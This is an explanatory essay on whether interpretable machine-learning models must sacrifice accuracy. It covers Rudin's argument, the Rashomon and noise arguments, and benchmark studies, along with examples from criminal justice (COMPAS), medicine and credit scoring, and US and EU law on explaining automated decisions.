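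## Accuracy against explainability in medicine, credit and criminal justice

People who choose a forest or a pretrained network over a model they can understand usually expect it to predict better. Many researchers assume that, as a rule, the easier a model is to explain, the less accurate it is. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA drew this trade-off as a chart, with neural networks at the accurate but hard-to-explain end and decision trees at the other. If the chart is right, hospitals, lenders and courts have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model they can explain.

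In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls the rule a myth and points out that the chart had no units on its axes and did not come from any data. Her claim is strongest for carefully prepared tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of previous arrests. On such tables, she argues, forests, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Even in image recognition, she says, some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further and say that an analyst can almost always find a model that is both accurate and readable.

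Rudin adds that a readable model can lead to higher accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. This is a good reason to start with a readable model, though a team could then fit a boosted model to the corrected data.

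### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with explanations. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if a company keeps it secret. Some of her arguments would hold even if black boxes were slightly more accurate.

A second model built to explain the original cannot match it everywhere, because then it could replace the original. It can also give the wrong reasons for the original's predictions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias. ProPublica had fitted its own weighted sum, in which race had a weight, to the COMPAS scores. Rudin objects that this does not show that COMPAS uses race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, and COMPAS may depend on them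 nonlinearly in a way that the weighted sum missed.

A judge also has to combine a score with facts that the score leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 answers. If staff have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, the chance of at least one mistake on a defendant's form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

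Rudin proposes two possible rules for such uses. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would make any organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Objections

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should usually matter more than explainability in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it was effective. By the same reasoning, a hospital could rely on an opaque model that had made accurate predictions for enough new patients. This argument is weakest for small datasets, because a hospital with 200 patients has too few outcomes to show that the model works.

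COMPAS, Rudin's main example, is also weaker evidence than it seems that simple models are as accurate as flexible ones. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that people could understand its formula if the company published it. A simple model that matches COMPAS shows that courts do not need a secret score, but it does not show that the simple model would match a well-tuned random forest.

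Readable models can also take more work to build. Finding the best short rule list or scorecard is computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. But she argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

Explaining a model also does not settle what it should aim for. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* gives the example of the algorithm that produced British pupils' grades when the pandemic prevented exams. Public policies are often compromises between people with different goals, but an algorithm needs a clear goal.

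*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends measuring the trade-off instead of assuming it. The analyst starts with a linear model or a small tree, then tries additive models and more complex ones, and records how much accuracy each step adds. In a dataset with 20 deaths, however, most of the differences between steps would be noise.

### Why a good simple model may exist

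Rudin's technical argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If a table is too small or noisy to show which of thousands of models is best, the set is large and varied, so it probably includes a simple model. Rudin offers this as a likely explanation, not a proof.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that so many models do about equally well on tabular data about people because of noise, meaning that the features only partly determine the outcome. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on whether he finds a job, which no prison record can show in advance.

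Suppose model A misclassifies 10% of cases and model B 20%, and a researcher flips each recorded outcome with a probability of 20%. Model A's error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and model B's becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to six. The error rates also become harder to measure precisely. On 200 test cases, the standard error for model A rises from 2.1 to 3.1 points.

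Semenova and colleagues proved that noise increases this variance and that higher variance loosens the bound on how much worse a model may do on new cases than on its training data. An analyst who sees performance drop in cross-validation will switch to a simpler kind of model, such as a shallower tree. A larger share of simpler models come close to the best, which the researchers proved for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed on 19 datasets. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees.

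The main proofs assume that a prediction is either right or wrong, that noise flips each outcome independently with a probability below one half, and that the analyst chooses from a finite list of models, at least one of which beats chance. Semenova and colleagues extend parts of the argument to noise that affects some cases more than others and to infinite sets of models. The argument also assumes that the analyst will choose simpler models, which the experiments support but no theorem can guarantee.

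Counting predictions only as right or wrong is a serious limitation when events are rare. In the invented pneumonia table, a rule that predicts survival for everyone is wrong for only 10% of patients. Even a model that used every patient's true risk would do little better, because few patients have a risk above 50%. The rule is therefore in the Rashomon set, even though it is useless. A hospital needs a simple model whose predicted risks are nearly as good as the best model's, and the theorem does not guarantee that one exists.

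#### Do pretrained models weaken the argument?

Pretrained networks weaken the Rashomon argument for small tables. The Rashomon set contains models whose error is close to the best model's, so a more accurate best model can exclude simple models that used to qualify. In the credit benchmark described earlier, TabPFN-3's AUC was 0.027 higher than logistic regression's at 750 rows. Baesens and colleagues report that pretrained models gained most on small and strongly imbalanced tables, where simple models should do nearly as well if the Rashomon argument holds. The noise argument depends on analysts controlling overfitting by choosing a simpler kind of model. A pretrained network controls overfitting through its prior, so it can stay flexible.

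This evidence does not refute Rudin, because the benchmark's logistic regression apparently had no terms for curved relationships. A scorecard with well-chosen income bands, or an additive model, might come closer to TabPFN-3. Baesens and colleagues also cite several studies of credit data in which readable methods lost little or no accuracy. A pretrained network could also help an analyst find a good readable model. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear regression to TabPFN's predictions, and an analyst could fit an additive model the same way, then test how much accuracy is lost.

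### Benchmarks of readable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. Additive models can fit curves, so this result does not show that a plain logistic regression would do as well. Some of the researchers helped develop IGANN, one of the additive models they compared, which learns its curves with small neural networks.

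Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, used far more data, with 79 datasets for yes-or-no outcomes and 137 for predicting a number. They tested 16 methods, counting a method twice if they used it for both tasks. Researchers usually call all 16 interpretable, so the study can help an analyst choose between them but cannot show how much accuracy they lose compared with a forest or a pretrained network.

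On the yes-or-no datasets, the explainable boosting machine, which adds up one step-shaped curve per feature, had a slight lead. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, was clearly the worst. The scores of the other methods, including logistic regression and small decision trees, overlapped too much to rank them reliably.

Billa and colleagues then split these datasets in half by various properties, including the number of rows, the number of features and the balance between the classes. The only clear pattern was that logistic regression ranked higher, and ordinary decision trees lower, on datasets where a single feature separated the classes well. They also trained a random forest to predict from a dataset's properties how far one method would beat another, but it rarely did better than guessing the average difference. An analyst with a small table therefore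 cannot use its size alone to choose between a logistic regression and an additive model.

When the outcome was a number, linear models were less accurate than flexible ones if the relationship was curved. The explainable boosting machine did best overall on these tasks, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did especially well on tables with few rows. The advantage of fitting curves is harder to see in classification, perhaps because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information per row than a number does.

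Billa and colleagues also tested the methods after changing the event rate in the test data, in some cases doubling or halving it. The rankings for yes-or-no outcomes still overlapped. The test of robustness was narrow because only the event rate changed. The main score, F1, combines the share of flagged cases that have the event with the share of events that the model flags. F1 changes with the event rate even if a model separates cases with and without the event as well as before.

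In the study, GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree, produced much smaller trees than the standard algorithm with only slightly lower accuracy, but training took about 100 times as long. The extra time would hardly matter on a table of 200 rows.

#### Two public policy problems

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable and black-box models on two problems where officials can act on only a quarter of cases. A school uses 1,044 student records to choose pupils for tutoring, and tax assessors use 21,613 house sales to choose homes for inspection. The table gives each model's overall accuracy and the share of cases in its top-ranked quarter that were failing pupils or expensive houses.

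| Model | Pupils: accuracy | Pupils: top quarter correct | Houses: accuracy | Houses: top quarter correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosting) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

Logistic regression matched boosting on the smaller dataset. On the larger one, boosting had almost the same accuracy as logistic regression but classified 100 more houses correctly for every 1,000 it ranked in the top quarter. Similar overall accuracy can hide a difference that matters to an organisation with limited resources.

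The size of that difference is doubtful, however. About a quarter of the houses were expensive, so if 85% of the quarter a model ranked highest were expensive, labelling only that quarter as expensive would classify 92.5% of all houses correctly. But XGBoost's reported accuracy was only 89%. The pupils' data were flawed because two features, absences and past failures, included the year for which the models predicted the grade, which made the task easier for every model.

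Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand readable models better than black boxes. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each participant saw one readable model and one black box, tried to predict a model's output for a given pupil or house, and tried to name its most important feature. Performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model, and participants found the readable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the top feature was the most important, which was not always true.

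Participants also saw a ranking of each model's most important features, even for the black boxes, so they could name the top feature without understanding how the model worked. The study shows that a summary can tell people roughly what a model does. It did not test whether they could check a calculation or notice a faulty rule, the tasks where a readable model should help most.

### Criminal justice

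The best-known test of simple models against a black box involves COMPAS. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, this tool turns a defendant's answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. *Psychological AI* notes that courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with simple models on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, about 45% of whom were arrested again within two years.

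| Method | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | up to 137 | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | 2 (age and previous convictions) | 66.8% |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 7 | 65.2% |

Differences of about one percentage point could easily be chance, so the four methods are best regarded as equally accurate. Each misclassified about one defendant in three. The flexible support vector machine did no better than a weighted sum of two numbers, probably because nothing in the data predicts rearrest well.

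Dressel and Farid also asked online volunteers with no legal training to predict rearrest from a short description, and groups of 20 were about as accurate as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was larger when participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right, which is closer to a judge's situation. Algorithms also did better when the description included more risk factors. People therefore match COMPAS only under some conditions, and the comparison does not help in choosing between a simple and a complex model.

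Rudin's group found an even simpler alternative to COMPAS, a short list of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Defendants can see when the model predicts an arrest partly because of their age, and can dispute whether age should be a factor.

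In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) compared simple models with flexible learners on the records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 US states in 1994. They used nine methods to predict six outcomes, from any arrest to an arrest for a fatal offence. Among criminologists, Berk and Bleich had argued in 2013 that complex methods predict reoffending much better than simple ones, while Tollenaar and van der Heijden had found no real advantage over logistic regression with well-prepared features.

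Zeng and colleagues found that boosting, support vector machines and ridge regression were about equally accurate across the range of trade-offs between missed offenders and false alarms. Their scorecards, which a program built by directly optimising small whole-number points, were often as accurate. Standard decision trees, which are also readable, were less accurate.

The researchers converted every feature to yes-or-no form, such as "released at age 18 to 24". This lets a weighted sum fit curved relationships, but it could also put methods that find their own cut-offs at a disadvantage. When the researchers restored the continuous features, most results changed little. The largest exception was a 7.7% improvement for one flexible method at predicting fatal violence. The records also lacked employment history and had almost nothing on education, so no model could learn from either.

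*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compared four readable methods with flexible learners and with two widely used risk scores, COMPAS and the Arnold PSA. On data from Florida and Kentucky, several readable models predicted as well as the flexible ones and better than the two scores. Models trained in one state did not transfer well to the other, so the researchers advise training a separate model for each place. Some places would then have only small tables to train on, and these studies provide no direct evidence for tables that small.

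### Medicine

In medicine, an apparent trade-off disappeared when researchers used a more accurate readable model. In the 1990s, a neural network predicted pneumonia deaths with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using the network on patients, because a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned the misleading link, described earlier, between asthma and a lower risk of death, and the network had probably learned it too.

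In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with interactions between pairs of features to about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma effect was visible in the model, so a doctor could remove it. A hospital with 200 patients could not expect the same result, because it would have far too few deaths to estimate the model's curves.

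The review by Christodoulou and colleagues found no average advantage for machine learning in the sounder medical comparisons, but the average hides cases where a flexible model is slightly better. To judge whether a small gain is worth an opaque model, a hospital can use net benefit, a measure that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1−t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk above which doctors treat. TP is the number of treated patients who would have had the event, and FP is the number treated unnecessarily. A doctor who sets t at 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each useful one, so each false positive counts as a ninth of a true positive. The table applies the formula to two invented models and 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the event.

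| | Readable model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 82 |
| False positives | 300 | 290 |
| False positives divided by 9 | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| Net true positives per 1,000 | 46.7 | 49.8 |

The flexible model yields about three more net true positives per 1,000 patients. This is equivalent to finding three more patients who need treatment with no extra false alarms, or sparing 28 patients an unnecessary treatment. A hospital with 200 such patients a year would gain about three net true positives over five years.

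Even a test on 1,000 patients would not reliably show that the gain is real. Suppose the models disagree on six patients with the event and about 50 without it, and four of the six are found only by the flexible model. The difference in net true positives then has a standard error of about 2.6 and a 95% interval from about −2 to 8, which includes zero.

The harm from poor calibration can far outweigh a small gain in ranking. In the study of blood clots by Yusufujiang and colleagues, a neural network missed far more clots at the 2% threshold than logistic regression did, although their AUCs were the same. The reported figures imply that about 18% of the patients had a clot, which gives logistic regression a net benefit of about 165 true positives per 1,000 patients and the network about 143. Sending every patient for further tests would have had a net benefit of about 163, so using the network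 at this threshold would have been worse than having no model.

A readable model that loses three net true positives per 1,000 would have to prevent at least that many errors in some other way to make up for the loss. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that showing doctors an explanation for each patient would do this. The benefit is more likely to come from finding a fault like the asthma effect before anyone uses the model.

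### Credit

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest's data. Her team entered an additive model instead of a black box and won one of the prizes.

The 2026 benchmark by Baesens and colleagues suggests that choosing a readable model can reduce accuracy, at least for plain logistic regression, which ranked borrowers less accurately than CatBoost and TabPFN-3 on the full-size datasets. This is compatible with the earlier finding on additive models, because they can fit curved relationships that plain logistic regression misses.

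Baesens and colleagues describe linear and logistic models as important reference models for regulators and the industry. A bank's estimates of default risk can determine how much capital it must hold, so supervisors examine the models behind them. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires such estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". A supervisor can check this directly in a logistic scorecard, for instance by confirming that more missed payments raise the predicted risk. Supervisors can also compare the scorecard's weights from year to year. A bank that proposes a complex model can show how much that model improves on the scorecard.

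A pretrained network is harder to examine in this way because its parameters were learned from artificial tables, not from the bank's loans. However, Baesens and colleagues suggest that using one network for several kinds of risk estimate might simplify a bank's validation and monitoring.

### What the law requires

The main laws on explaining automated decisions in the United States and the European Union give people a right to reasons but do not require an interpretable model. The laws differ in what counts as a reason.

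#### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons, and the lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

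One method the commentary accepts for choosing the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. For a logistic regression that predicts default, the lender multiplies each weight by the applicant's difference from the average, as in this invented example.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Added to log-odds of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
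| Share of credit limit in use | 90% | 40% | 0.02 per point | 1.00 |
| Accounts opened this year | 3 | 1 | 0.20 each | 0.40 |
| Years in current job | 1 | 6 | −0.05 per year | 0.25 |

The lender would list the reasons in this order. These numbers are also the SHAP values of a logistic regression with independent features. A lender with a boosted model can calculate SHAP values too, but their order may depend on the reference group. The commentary permits some variation in the order, because it also allows a comparison with applicants who only just passed. The notice need not say how a factor counted against the applicant or what change would have led to approval.

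#### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

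The Court ruled that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not. If a company says the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

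The ruling requires an explanation that a customer can understand. Publishing the weights of a logistic regression would therefore probably not satisfy it without a plain explanation, but an accurate counterfactual for a random forest might. Rudin instead wants a model that experts can check, and the Court did not adopt anything like her proposed ban on black boxes.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person can ask the organisation that made the decision what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. These systems include those used for credit scoring of individuals and several used in policing and the courts. Most medical prediction software is high-risk because it is a medical device, a separate category that Article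 86 does not cover.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. It does not specify a type of model, so a developer can try to meet the requirement with documentation and post hoc explanations. The Act also forbids some practices outright, including predicting from profiling or personality traits alone that a person will commit a crime.

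The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a separate chapter, so the postponement does not obviously cover it.

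#### American courts and hospitals

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing although the defendant could not examine how its developer calculated it. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score could not be the deciding factor.

US law gives developers of medical software an incentive to make its recommendations explainable. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. A published scorecard can meet that condition more easily than a pretrained network, but developers whose software does not meet it may still seek approval for it as a device.
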